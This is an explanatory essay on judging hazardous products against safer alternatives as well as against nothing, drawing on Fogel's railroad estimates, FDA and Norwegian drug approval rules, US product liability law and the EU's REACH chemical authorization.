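# Measuring a hazardous product's benefit against safer alternatives rather than against nothing

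## What it means to compare a product with its alternatives

Makers of hazardous products often defend them by arguing that the benefit to users exceeds the harm. People have debated this claim over the painkiller Vioxx and over tetraethyl lead, which fuel companies sold from 1923 to stop engines from knocking. They now debate it over advanced AI.

The claim that a product "does more good than harm" is incomplete, and nobody can check it, until the speaker specifies what people would have without the product. A benefit is the difference between life with the product and life without it. Without it, people may have nothing in its place, they may have another product that does nearly the same job with less harm, or some may switch while others go without.

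### Gross and incremental benefit

The *baseline* is the situation an analyst compares a product with to measure its benefit or harm. The analyst chooses the baseline, possibly for convenience. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if nobody had made or sold the product. No one can observe it, but it is a matter of fact, and evidence can bear on it.

The *gross benefit* of a product is its benefit compared with having nothing in its place. Its *incremental benefit* is its benefit beyond that of a named alternative. Suppose a pill lowers a patient's pain from 8 to 3 on a ten-point scale. Its gross benefit is 5 points. If an older pill would have lowered the pain to 4, the new pill's incremental benefit is 1 point. Similarly, a product has a total harm and an extra harm beyond that of the alternative.

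Let B stand for benefit and H for harm, both in the same units and both measured against having nothing. Let p be the product and a the alternative. The product beats nothing if

B_p − H_p > 0

and it beats the alternative only if

(B_p − B_a) > (H_p − H_a)

To pass the test, a product's extra benefit over the alternative has to exceed its extra harm. Equivalently, the product's net benefit, B_p − H_p, has to exceed the alternative's, B_a − H_a. The test against nothing is the special case in which the alternative has no benefit and no harm. Deaths, money and convenience are hard to put into one unit, but even when people agree on how to do that, the choice of baseline still matters.

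The figures in this table are an invented example.

| | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Alternative | 92 | 5 | 87 |
| Difference | 8 | 25 | −17 |

The product easily passes when compared with nothing, with a net value of 70. It fails when compared with the alternative because it provides 8 more units of benefit but causes 25 more units of harm, a net loss of 17. A maker who advertises the 70 and a critic who cites the loss of 17 are both telling the truth.

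A comparison is meaningless if it uses one baseline for benefit and another for harm. Subtracting the product's extra harm of 25 from its whole benefit of 100 gives an apparent gain of 75, but this figure doesn't compare the product with either the alternative or nothing. Subtracting the full harm of 30 from the extra benefit of 8 has the same flaw and makes the product look worse than it is.

Economists reach the same result through *opportunity cost*, the value of the best option that a person gives up by making a choice. Someone who takes the product when the alternative is available gives up 87 to get 70. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010), a review of how economic historians value inventions, describes how a common technique called growth accounting leaves out opportunity cost. The technique adds up what a new technology contributed to output, and implicitly treats the labor and capital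 involved as if they would otherwise have stood idle. It therefore gives a larger figure than a method that accounts for what those resources would have produced elsewhere.

### The share of users who would switch

Often only some users would take the alternative, though the comparison so far has assumed that all or none would. Suppose the product disappears, a share q of its users takes the alternative, and the rest take nothing. If benefits and harms fall evenly across users, the world without the product is worth 87q in the invented example, while the product is worth 70. Having the product is therefore better than not having it only if 70 > 87q, or q is below about 0.80.

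If half the users would have switched, the baseline is worth 43.5 and the product adds 26.5. If nine in ten would have switched, the baseline is worth 78.3 and the product leaves people worse off by 8.3. When both net values are positive, the product does worse than the baseline if the share of users who would have switched exceeds (B_p − H_p) / (B_a − H_a). A better alternative lowers this threshold. If its net value were 140 instead of 87, the product would do worse than the baseline if more than half its users would have switched. If the alternative's net value is lower than the product's, the threshold is above 1 and the product does better than the baseline whatever users would have done.

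Some users might also turn to something worse than nothing. If everyone who does not take the alternative uses a third product with a net value of −20, the baseline becomes 87q − 20(1 − q), and the threshold rises to about 0.84 because the original product compares better against a worse fallback.

Two people can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about the product because they treat q differently. They can set q at 0, which credits the product with its entire gross benefit, set it at 1, which requires the product to beat the best safer alternative, or try to estimate it from evidence about what users would have done. In the invented example, the product passes if q is below 0.80 and fails if it is above.

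### Fogel's measurement of the railroads

The classic attempt to measure a technology against its substitutes concerns American railroads. It measures only benefit, but it shows how much the choice of baseline can change the estimate.

In the mid-twentieth century, many historians thought the railroad had been indispensable to American growth, and they had strong evidence. Boats carried six times as much freight as railroads in 1851–1852, but by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, replied that this shift proves only that railroads were cheaper, not how much cheaper. He imagined a Chicago wheat shipper who makes nine cents of profit on a ninety-cent bushel. If rail saves him two cents a bushel, his profit rises by 22 percent, and he and all his competitors will abandon the boats.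 Yet the whole country would have saved only $3.3 million on all the wheat, in an economy of about $12 billion.

Market share is weak evidence of incremental benefit, because a product can take over a market by being slightly better than what came before. Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* (2013) condenses Fogel's lesson into a question to ask of any new product: "What is it substituting for?"

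Fogel called his measure the *social saving*. He took the farm goods shipped in 1890 from the big Midwestern markets, such as Chicago and St. Louis, to the cities of the East and South. He compared what it cost to move them with what it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places without railroads. Leunig writes the general formula as the fall in unit cost multiplied by the quantity after the innovation. If a million people each pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

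Fogel began with the horse-drawn wagon as the only alternative to the railroad. Moving a ton one mile cost less than a cent by rail and about 25 cents by wagon. About 12.7 million tons of corn and wheat traveled an average of perhaps 900 miles, so rail saved about $2.9 billion on grain. Including livestock and the cost of roads, Fogel put the total saving at around $4 billion, more than a third of gross national product.

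But shippers could also send goods by water. All the Midwestern market cities in Fogel's study stood on navigable lakes or rivers, and 32 of the 43 most important destination cities were on waterways still in use in 1890. The published water rates were lower than the rail rates, and on those rates alone, the country would have saved $38 million by using boats. Fogel then added the costs that the rates left out.

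| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Saving from railroads on published rates | −38 |
| Cargo lost in transit | 6 |
| Moving goods between vessels | 16 |
| Extra stocks, because boats were slow and water routes closed for five months | 48 |
| Wagon haulage to cities away from water | 20 |
| Public spending on canals and rivers | 18 |
| Social saving | 70 |

The entry for extra stocks includes an opportunity cost. Merchants would have had to hold about half a year's shipments in the cities, worth some $297 million. Fogel counted 6 percent of that sum as a cost, because the merchants could have invested the money elsewhere, and added about $30 million for storage.

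The total of $70 million is about 0.6 percent of national product, which Fogel rounded up to "about 1 per cent" in the article. Even if the railroads had carried these goods for free, the saving would have reached only 1.3 percent. The trains and cargo are nearly identical in his two calculations, but changing the baseline from wagons to boats cut the estimated benefit from more than a third of national product to less than 1 percent.

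### From farm goods to the whole economy

Fogel's 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, added the shorter hauls between farms and their nearest markets. The railroad mattered more for these hauls because many farms were far from water and would otherwise have depended on wagons. Davis, an economic historian who reviewed the book, reports that Fogel estimated the saving on these hauls at 2.8 percent of national product by one method and 2.1 percent by another.

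The two methods differ in how they treat farms that could not have survived without a railroad. The higher estimate includes the cost of carting their produce by wagon, even where that cost would have exceeded the value of the crop. A farmer facing that cost would have stopped farming there, so the lower estimate counts the lost value of the land instead. As Leunig observes, the railroad's yearly benefit to a piece of land cannot have exceeded the value of what the land produced. The same limit applies to any product whose substitute is so bad that people would rather go without. The realistic baseline is then having neither the product nor the substitute, and the cost of forcing everyone onto the substitute exaggerates the product's benefit.

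Fogel then extended the calculation to all freight, though not to passengers. According to Leunig, his upper estimate of the railroads' social saving was 4.7 percent of gross national product in 1890. Later economists often cite 2.7 percent, but that figure appears to cover only farm goods, because it equals the sum of the 0.6 percent for long hauls and the 2.1 percent for short ones.

The saving varied widely between places, which these totals don't show. Replacing wagons accounted for 85 percent of Fogel's higher estimate. Albert Fishlow, who made a similar study of the railroads before the Civil War, attributed only 8 percent of the saving to the main trunk lines, which carried much of the traffic but often ran where canals already gave good service. Water transport, the alternative to rail, was easily available to a grain merchant in Chicago but almost useless to a farmer many miles from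 a river, so a single national value of q, as used in the invented example, would describe neither well.

### Criticism of the estimate

Fogel knew that some of the errors in a social saving make it too large. His method holds the pattern of shipments fixed, but without railroads, farmers would have grown more food near the eastern cities, and people would have shipped less of everything as the price of shipping rose. The economists Boyd and Walton objected in 1972 to the assumption that buyers ignore price. Leunig calculates the size of this error when demand falls in proportion to a rise in price. If an innovation halves the price, the true gain to consumers is 69 percent of the social saving, and if it cuts the price to a tenth, the gain is only 26 percent. Fogel accepted the point in 1979. It did little to weaken his original argument that railroads were not indispensable, because even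 his generous estimate of the saving was small.

Another objection is that the price and supply of an alternative might be different if the product were gone. McClelland (1968), in *Railroads, American Growth, and the New Economic History*, argued that Fogel's and Fishlow's measurements "bear no direct relationship to what they claim to measure". Fogel treated the rates that boat operators charged in 1890 as the real cost of water transport. But many canal operators had cut their rates to compete with railroads, and without railroads they might have charged monopoly prices. Boats would also have had to carry far more cargo. Fogel had considered this for the Erie Canal, which carried 3.2 million tons in 1890 and had room for 10 million. He conceded that the diverted traffic might overload it, and proposed using the costs of the larger New York State Barge Canal in that case.

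The most damaging criticism is that the social saving may be too small, because it counts what shippers save on transport but not what cheap transport makes possible in other industries. Paul David argued in 1969 that cheaper freight let other producers grow and lower their own costs, and suggested that the full benefit could be ten times Fogel's figure. He gave no examples of such industries, but Leunig offers Sears, a mail-order firm that needed fast, reliable delivery across the country and whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages.

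Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) estimate a related effect in *Growth Off the Rails*, using nineteenth-century census data on manufacturing in each county. On average, factories spent about 80 cents on materials, labor and capital for every dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg interpret the gap as evidence that markups, scarce credit and similar obstacles kept factories inefficiently small, so that an additional dollar's worth of goods cost less than a dollar to make. Fogel's method assumes that the value of additional goods equals the cost of making them. If the value is higher, a railroad that leads factories to expand creates a gain that freight costs don't reflect.

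They then modeled the United States of 1890 without railroads. With the population held fixed, the country's aggregate productivity, meaning the value of output beyond the cost of inputs, falls by 5.5 percent. This comes on top of Fogel's 2.7 percent for direct transport costs, so the total loss is about three times his. If the population can shrink because fewer immigrants come, the loss is 27 percent. The model keeps workers as well off as before and lets their number fall, so the 27 percent partly reflects a smaller population and does not measure how much poorer each person would have been. The 27 percent also depends on treating the gap between revenue and spending as inefficiency. Even the 5.5 percent is enough to undermine the use of a social saving as an upper limit. For a hazardous product, B_p and B_a, as well as the harms, therefore have to include effects on people who never buy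 either product.

Fogel's critics also disagree with him about substitutes that nobody built. He argued that a country without railroads would have dug 37 more canals, totaling some 5,000 miles, and he planned the routes from detailed maps of the terrain. In his figures, as Davis reports them, these canals and better roads cut the saving on short hauls from 2.8 to 1.2 percent by one method and from 2.1 to 1.0 percent by the other. Later work finds that such substitutes would have helped much less. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, estimated that removing the railroads would have cut the value of farmland by 64 percent. Feasible new waterways would have made up 13 percent of that loss, and better country roads 20 percent. Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, estimated that the proposed canals would have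 reduced a 27 percent loss only to 24 percent.

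## The case for measuring benefit against nothing

One reason to measure a product's benefit against nothing is that the benefit of a substitute can be uncertain. Fogel proposed 37 canals that could have substituted for railroads, but they were never built, and economists still disagree about how much good they would have done. Defenders of this baseline add that users really did receive the benefit. If a pill takes a patient's pain from 8 to 3, her relief is no smaller because the pharmacy also stocks another pill. An analyst who uses this baseline also can't be accused of comparing a real product with an ideal one.

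### What a placebo trial can establish

Pain often fades without treatment, so a fall in a patient's pain score from 8 to 3 does not prove that the pill worked. Patients may also feel better because they expect to, and a hopeful doctor may record an improvement that isn't there. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, says in its regulation *Adequate and well-controlled studies* that the purpose of drug trials is to separate the drug's effect from influences like these.

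In a typical placebo trial, researchers randomly give some patients the drug and others an identical-looking pill with no active ingredient, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. If pain falls by 5 points on the drug and by 2 on the placebo, the drug accounts for 3 of the 5 points. A placebo is a slightly stricter baseline than nothing, because people who take no pill don't get the benefit of expecting one to work.

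A trial against an existing drug can be harder to interpret. If patients do equally well on the old drug and the new one, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have, because the patients would have recovered anyway. A placebo group distinguishes these cases. Companies sometimes add an established drug to a placebo-controlled trial just to check that the trial can detect an effect. *The evidence base for psychotropic drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency*, a review of psychiatric and related drugs, found that 9 of 26 approvals rested on trials that included an established drug but never compared the new one with it.

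A result against placebo also keeps its meaning when the standard treatment changes. Glaus, Herrle and colleagues (2026), in *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials*, examined 321 uses of new drugs that European regulators approved between 2011 and 2024. Companies had tested the drug against the treatment that a German federal committee considered appropriate, in at least one group of patients, for only 58 percent of these uses. Timing may explain part of the shortfall, because the committee usually chooses that treatment years after the trials begin, and it may not have been standard when the company designed them. If a company had to beat the best treatment available at approval, it would have to guess years ahead what that treatment would be.

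### Users who differ

A product that is worse on average can still be the best one for some people. In the 1990s, some AIDS patients could not tolerate the standard drug for a kind of pneumonia. Another drug, atovaquone, had done worse than the standard one in a broad group of patients, but the FDA approved it for those who could not take the standard drug. The agency explained in its *Statement Regarding the Demonstrations of Effectiveness of Human Drug Products and Devices* (1995) that these patients had, in effect, no alternative.

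In the invented example, every patient got a benefit of 70 from the product or 87 from the alternative. Suppose instead that the alternative is worth 87 to 90 patients in every 100 and nothing to the other 10, while the product is still worth 70 to everyone. The alternative is still better on average, at 78.3 against 70. But if the 10 switch to the product while the 90 stay on the alternative, the 10 gain a total of 700 and the other 90 lose nothing.

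More generally, let N_p and N_a be the net values of the product and the alternative to a particular user. If each user takes whichever is better, or neither when both do more harm than good, then adding the product to the market gives that user a gain of

max(N_p, N_a, 0) − max(N_a, 0)

This is never negative, so when people choose well and bear the consequences themselves, a further option cannot hurt them.

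The argument depends on who takes the product. Each patient who does well on the alternative and switches loses 17. If 42 of the 90 switch, they lose a total of 714, more than the other 10 gain. Doctors can prevent this only if they can tell the two groups apart. The FDA acknowledges in *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) that it may refuse a drug whose risks some patients would accept, for example when the benefit varies widely and serious, irreversible harm is hard to predict.

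Regulators can also give unusual patients access to a drug without approving it for general sale. From 1941 until the early 1990s, Norway had a "need clause", under which officials could refuse a safe and effective drug because existing drugs already met the need. *Less Is More* (Hobæk and Lie, 2019) reports that Norwegian doctors could still obtain an unregistered drug for a particular patient through a simple application, and that many did. Variation among users is therefore a better argument for letting some people have a product than for selling it to everyone.

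### What a seller owes

Sellers ordinarily do not have to offer the best possible product. A baker may sell bread even if the shop next door sells better bread, because customers can judge for themselves and may prefer a cheaper or nearer loaf. If only the best product could be sold, its maker would have a monopoly. Even the Norwegian officials, who wanted as few drugs on the market as possible, usually let at least two or three companies sell the same drug to keep prices competitive. They also normally accepted that a drug was needed if it was cheaper than an otherwise identical one.

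The comparison with bread works less well when buyers cannot judge the alternatives. Drug labels usually don't say how a new drug compares with older ones. Glaus and colleagues cite a national survey in which almost three-quarters of American physicians wrongly believed that FDA approval meant a drug was at least about as effective as other approved drugs. The comparison also fails when the harm falls on people other than the buyer, such as a child who finds a parent's opioid tablets.

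### How the United States approves drugs

To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must show that the drug works and is safe. *Public Law 87-781* (1962) requires "substantial evidence" that it works, defined as well-controlled investigations from which experts could conclude "that the drug will have the effect it purports or is represented to have". The definition does not mention other drugs. Since every drug can have adverse effects, the FDA interprets "safe" to mean that the benefits outweigh the risks. In the notation used earlier, a company has to show that B_p − H_p is positive, but has no general duty to show that it exceeds B_a − H_a.

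By the 1990s, some manufacturers were complaining that the FDA in practice expected new products, especially high-risk medical devices, to beat existing ones, and that this made it unreasonably difficult to develop treatments and bring them to market. The FDA replied in its 1995 statement that it reviews each product's effectiveness on its own merits. It said that it does not require a new product to be more effective than existing ones, and does not always require a comparison with them. It added that companies usually show effectiveness against a placebo for most products that treat serious illness or relieve symptoms.

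The same statement makes exceptions for diseases that are life-threatening, can cause irreversible damage, as a stroke can, or are contagious and dangerous to others. A new treatment for one of these must be as effective as approved ones. Comparing a new drug with nothing leaves out what patients lose by not taking a better one. A patient who takes a weaker drug for a heart attack may not get a chance to try a stronger one later.

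Existing treatments also affect how much harm the FDA will accept. In its 2023 guidance, the FDA says it may accept greater risk when no treatment is available or when patients do not respond to the available ones, and is likely to accept less when many safer treatments exist. It also has a faster route to approval for drugs against serious diseases that offer patients a "meaningful therapeutic benefit" over existing treatments. So a company can prove that its drug works without comparing it to any other drug, but the FDA makes at least a rough comparison when it decides whether the harm is acceptable.

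Critics want the comparison with existing drugs to be explicit. Marcia Angell argued for this while she was editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as Citeline's *Comparative Trials Urged By NEJM Departing Editor To Deter "Me-Too" Drugs* reported. *A New Approach to Psychiatric Drug Approval in Europe* (Barbui and Bighelli, 2013) objected that Europe's similar standard, which it calls "absolute efficacy", can admit drugs with a less favorable profile than those already on sale. In the review of 26 European approvals, 21 included no evidence that the new drug was better than an established one. This does not show that the new drugs were worse, because only 3 of the 21 had failed to show superiority in a trial designed to do so, and the other 18 had not gone through such a trial.

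Glaus and colleagues write that companies are also unlikely to fill this gap after approval. They found that the share of drug uses tested against an appropriate treatment fell from 78 percent in 2011–2012 to 39 percent in 2023–2024. Over the same period, the share that rested on trials with no comparison group rose from 3 to 25 percent. Without a second group, it is harder to separate the drug's effect from everything else that happens to the patients, so these trials lose the main advantage of a placebo comparison.

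### From "it works" to "the harm was needed"

Suppose a surgeon cures a patient through a foot-long incision. The patient is better off than he would have been without an operation, but if an inch-long incision would have cured him just as well, the cure does not justify the longer wound. Measuring a product's benefit against nothing shows whether the product works. To justify the harm it causes, especially to people who never agreed to it, a defender has to show that the harm was needed.

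The defender wants to conclude from B_p − H_p > 0 that the harm was justified. This does not follow if an available alternative has a higher net value, as in the invented example. The defender can fix this by adding the premise that no acceptable substitute exists, meaning that B_a − H_a is zero or less for every alternative. A product with a positive net value is then better than all the alternatives.

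The weaker premise that no alternative has a higher net value than the product would also be enough. But the defender needs figures for the alternatives to support it, and a comparison with nothing doesn't provide them. It is easier to assert that no alternative would work. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who developed leaded gasoline, claimed in 1925 that lead was the only material for the job.

A more recent example is Dsuvia, an opioid about ten times as strong as fentanyl, which the FDA approved in November 2018 during an epidemic of opioid overdoses. *What is Dsuvia* (Jackson, 2018) reported that Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, defended the decision by citing the drug's "unique aspects". This defense may be correct, but it depends on how Dsuvia differs from other painkillers, so a placebo trial could not confirm it.

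Gottlieb himself seems to have found the usual standard inadequate for opioids. In remarks published by the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2018) after the approval, he suggested considering whether new opioids should have to be "sufficiently better than existing drugs" to justify entering the market. The FDA concluded that it needed new authority from Congress to impose such a rule, according to Pink Sheet's *New Opioid Approval Standard Intended To Drive Development Into Other Therapeutics*. In March 2019, Gottlieb asked a Senate committee for a standard requiring a new opioid to be significantly safer or more effective than one already approved, as Brennan (2019) reported in *Gottlieb Seeks New Comparative Approval Standard for Opioids*.

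Three months later, the FDA published draft guidance, *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019), that shows the limits of what the agency could do under existing law. In it, the FDA asks companies how their drug compares with approved painkillers, and counts the risks to people other than the patient, including children and visitors in the home. But the guidance states that superiority "is not a requirement for approval". The latest version, *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026), is still a draft.

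Norwegian regulators asked whether a drug was needed before they let a company sell it. Hobæk and Lie describe how the regulators treated cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics. Three were on the Norwegian market by 1971, and by 1979 the regulators had rejected at least ten more for lack of need. They accepted a new one only if, in some situation, it was a better choice than every other antibiotic on sale. They worried that convenient new antibiotics would encourage overuse and breed resistant bacteria, which can infect people who never took the drug.

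The Norwegian system also shows why a legislature might prefer the American rule. Health officials deliberately left "need" undefined so that they could use their own judgment, and companies could not appeal the substance of a decision. A company that has to show its drug beats a placebo knows much more clearly what it must prove. Norway gave up the need clause, over its health directorate's objections, to join the European single market.

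When a product clearly has a good substitute, regulators may be able to act before anyone has settled how harmful the product is. Women once took hormone pills such as Primodos to test for pregnancy, and experts disagreed about the evidence that the pills caused birth defects. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* attributes the decision to act in Norway and some other countries to a consensus that the pills were unnecessary. A non-invasive test already existed, so withdrawing the pills would not harm patients. The pills worked, but they offered almost no benefit over the existing test, so even an uncertain risk could outweigh that benefit.

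### When nothing is the right baseline

If people would otherwise have nothing, a comparison with nothing measures what the product adds. Even the German committee, whose job includes finding the established treatment to compare a new drug with, sometimes concludes that there isn't one to use. Glaus and colleagues examined 649 patient groups, and the committee had chosen supportive care or "watchful waiting" (monitoring without treatment) as the comparison for 89 of them, about one in seven.

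A substitute may also exist that the product's users cannot tolerate, afford or get, in which case the share who would switch, q, is zero for them. Often this is true of only some users, and the case for measuring against nothing covers only them. In September 2025, the FDA said that doctors still commonly prescribe opioids for chronic pain because effective alternatives are limited. The right baseline may be untreated pain for a patient who has tried the alternatives without success, and another treatment for a patient who has not tried them.

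Someone who defends a product by saying it has no substitute must also consider safer versions of the product itself. The FDA's 2023 guidance gives the example of a drug with serious risks that still provides a meaningful benefit at a lower dose, where the risk is more acceptable. That alternative doesn't depend on a rival company inventing anything. Comparing the higher dose with a placebo would show that it works, but not that patients needed to take the extra risk.

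## The case for measuring against the best safer alternative

People who measure a hazardous product against its best safer alternative argue that the maker cannot justify a harm by pointing to a benefit that people could have had without that harm.

### Options and risks

In the 1970s, engineers and regulators often tried to judge whether a technology was safe enough by setting an acceptable level of risk, such as one death a year for every million people exposed. In *Acceptable Risk*, first published in 1981, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1984) argued that no such level exists. People accept options, and a risk is only one part of an option. Suppose a commuter drives to work because there is no train. When a railway line opens, driving is as risky as before but may no longer be the best choice. A large risk can therefore be acceptable when every other option is worse, and a small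 one can be unacceptable when people could avoid it while giving up almost nothing.

A limit on risk is based only on the product's harm (H_p). A choice between the product and an alternative also depends on the product's benefit (B_p) and the alternative's benefit (B_a) and harm (H_a). Fischhoff (1994), in an article also titled *Acceptable Risk*, applied this reasoning even to risks that regulators consider too small to matter. He added that any decision about whether a risk is acceptable should take into account the views of everyone who may be exposed to it.

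A common way to avoid this comparison is what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, called the "sheer size fallacy", the argument that people who accept one risk must accept any smaller one. For example, someone might tell people to tolerate a chemical because it is less likely to kill them than lightning. That doesn't help anyone decide, because nobody can choose between the chemical and lightning. Hansson wrote that people deciding on a pesticide should compare it with other pesticides, or with ways of controlling pests without one. The climate scientist Judith Curry reprinted much of his essay on her blog, and Curry (2013), in *Fallacies of risk*, commented that each fallacy has a converse. A critic who rejects a product because it is riskier than some unrelated thing that people already reject is making the same mistake.

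Mary O'Brien, a botanist who campaigned against pesticides, drew a more radical conclusion. In an essay from the winter of 1992–93, she complained that risk assessors try to work out how much damage people should be allowed to do, instead of how little they could do. She gave the example of a company that used chlorine to make cardboard bright white. An assessor would ask whether fish could still reproduce downstream of the mill, but not whether the cardboard had to be white. In her book *Making Better Environmental Decisions* (2000), she argued that damage is unacceptable when reasonable alternatives exist. In a review of the same title, Gros found her case against risk assessment more vigorous than her account of how to replace it.

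In *Making Good Decisions* (1995), published in Rachel's Environment & Health Weekly, the environmental writer Peter Montague showed how the method would work, crediting O'Brien with his main ideas. In his example, a town decides to burn its waste, and a consultant then calculates that the incinerator will harm only one in a million neighbors. Montague would have the town first consider its options for dealing with the waste. It could recycle some of it, remove the toxic materials and bury the rest, or ban products that are hard to dispose of, such as batteries containing mercury. Only then would an assessor estimate the risk of each option.

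Montague's slogan, "No risk is acceptable if it is avoidable", goes further than Fischhoff and his colleagues did. People can avoid almost any risk if they give up enough. In the invented example, the product has a net value of 70 and the alternative 87. A third option with a benefit of 50 and a harm of 1 would do the least harm, but its net value would be only 49, so people who chose it would lose far more benefit than they gained in safety. Montague avoided this result elsewhere in the article by asking for the least damaging option that still brings "sufficient benefits". O'Brien's word "reasonable" has the same function, but courts and regulators who apply the principle have to decide what the word means.

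### Reasonable alternative designs

If one ladder in a thousand leaves the factory with a cracked rung, a jury can compare it with the other 999. Clune (2024) points out in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that this comparison doesn't help when the design makes every ladder dangerous, so the jury needs a different baseline.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, publishes summaries of the law that many courts follow. Under section 2(b) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and leaving out that design made the product "not reasonably safe". FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* reports that the professors who drafted the rule said they were describing what most courts already did.

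The injured person normally has to prove that such a design existed. New Jersey's model jury instructions describe it as "practical, feasible, and safer overall". The word "overall" excludes a design that would have saved the victim but created an equal or greater danger for others. The design doesn't have to have been on sale, and the victim doesn't have to build a prototype. An expert's testimony that the maker could practically have adopted the design may be enough.

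The Restatement sets no fixed limit on the cost of a safer design. Juries weigh the injuries the safer design would have prevented against its production cost and its effects on the product's usefulness, durability and appearance. Suppose a guard would add $20 to the cost of a machine and prevent one $500,000 injury for every 10,000 machines. It would save an average of $50 in injury costs per machine, so leaving it out makes the machine's design defective. If the guard also slowed the work enough to cost the owner $40, its total cost would be $60, and the maker could reasonably leave it out.

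Victims have sometimes tried to measure products against having no product at all, arguing that a whole category, such as cigarettes, handguns or above-ground swimming pools, does more harm than good. Toke (1996), in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, reported that American courts had accepted this argument only three times and legislatures had overridden all three decisions. He argued that courts are the wrong place to decide whether society should have a product at all.

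An injured consumer usually cannot win by showing that a product does more harm than good. This is almost the reverse of the rule for drug approval, which does not require a company to show that its drug beats any other. Under the Restatement's separate rule for prescription drugs, a drug's design is defective only if well-informed doctors would not prescribe it to any class of patients. A drug that is worse for most people can therefore still pass because it is the best one for a few.

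A maker can also describe the product's purpose so narrowly that no alternative serves it. The Restatement's comments give the example of a toy gun that fires hard pellets and can injure children. If the purpose is to give children a toy gun, a gun with soft pellets is an obvious alternative. But if the purpose is to give them a realistic one, the danger is part of what the buyer wants, and no safer gun would serve that purpose. The drafters left open the possibility of courts finding such a product defective without an alternative, if its danger is extreme and its value negligible. Toke had urged the institute to remove this exception from an earlier draft, because he feared that courts would apply it so broadly that the requirement of an alternative would mean little.

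Not all states require the victim to prove that a safer alternative existed. Clune counts sixteen jurisdictions that weigh risks against usefulness and require proof of an alternative design, and seven states that still use an older test based on how safe consumers expect a product to be. Nebraska's supreme court rejected the requirement in 1987 because it would bring back the burden this area of law was meant to remove. Rhode Island courts have argued that a manufacturer, as an expert in its field, knows more than the person it injured. California goes further in cases where juries weigh risks and benefits. Once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

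The difference may be smaller in practice than in the written rules. According to a survey Clune cites, victims in states that use the consumer test almost always presented an alternative design, even though they did not have to. It is hard to persuade a jury that a product should have been safer without describing how.

### Authorization of chemicals in the European Union

The European Union puts the burden on the company. Under its main chemicals law, a 2006 regulation known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), officials keep a list of especially dangerous substances that companies may use only with permission. Some of these substances have a level of exposure that scientists consider safe. A company that keeps exposure adequately controlled can get permission on that ground. For many others, including carcinogens with no known safe dose, it has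 to meet the conditions of Article 60(4):

- the social and economic benefits of the use outweigh the risk to health and the environment; and
- there are no suitable alternative substances or technologies.

The benefits condition resembles the test against nothing, B_p − H_p > 0. The alternatives condition adds the premise a defender of the product needs to argue from "it works" to "the harm was needed". A company has to satisfy both conditions, so even an enormous benefit is not enough if a suitable substitute exists.

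An alternative is suitable if it lowers the overall risk and is technically and economically feasible. REACH sets no maximum price for alternatives. The company submits an analysis of the alternatives with its permit application, and the European Commission decides. In 2019, the EU's General Court annulled a permit for two lead-based pigments used in paints and road markings. Sweden had challenged the permit, arguing that safer pigments were already on sale. The court held that the company had to prove there was no suitable alternative, and that the Commission could not grant a permit while it had real doubts about this. The EU's highest court upheld the judgment in 2021.

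After the 2019 judgment, the Commission began to assess separately whether a suitable alternative exists in the EU generally and whether the applicant can use it. A small factory may need new equipment before it can switch to a substitute that its competitors already use. It can still get a permit, but only with a plan and a timetable for switching.

Slow decisions weaken the rule, because a company that applies on time may keep using the substance until the Commission decides. The European Ombudsman recommended that the Commission promptly dismiss applications with too little information, but the Commission did not accept this, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission fails to address delays in the authorisation procedure for chemicals*. A company can therefore benefit, at least for a while, from the doubts left by its own poor analysis of alternatives.

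### Essential uses

A product may have no suitable alternative and still not be badly needed. Governments addressed this in 1992 under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, by agreeing to exempt a use of a banned chemical only if it met two conditions. The use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and there had to be no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment. A wax that makes racing skis slightly faster would fail the first condition even if no other wax were as fast.

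The Commission adopted similar criteria for the most harmful chemicals in April 2024. Under its definition, an alternative has to be safer and perform well enough for society to accept it, but it doesn't have to perform as well as the original. A company that wanted an exemption would have to justify it. The Commission set no limit on how much more an alternative may cost. Its criteria are guidance, but they bind companies where EU lawmakers write them into particular laws.

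The Commission had planned to do this in a revision of REACH that it announced in 2020. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the Commission drafted a proposal in September 2025, but its internal review board rejected it that month. On April 27, 2026, Jessika Roswall, the EU's environment commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision. *EU REACH regulation* (Ranger, 2026) reports that the Commission thought reopening the law would not help when industry needed certainty. Industry groups welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed it, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*.

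The Commission can still amend the technical annexes without a vote in Parliament, but changes to the authorization procedure no longer appear to be under consideration. According to the National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, it was still unclear by late August 2026 which amendments the Commission would pursue. El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026) confirmed in September that REACH remained fully in force. Companies therefore still have to meet the conditions of Article 60(4), but REACH does not require them to show that society needs the use.

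### The asbestos dispute

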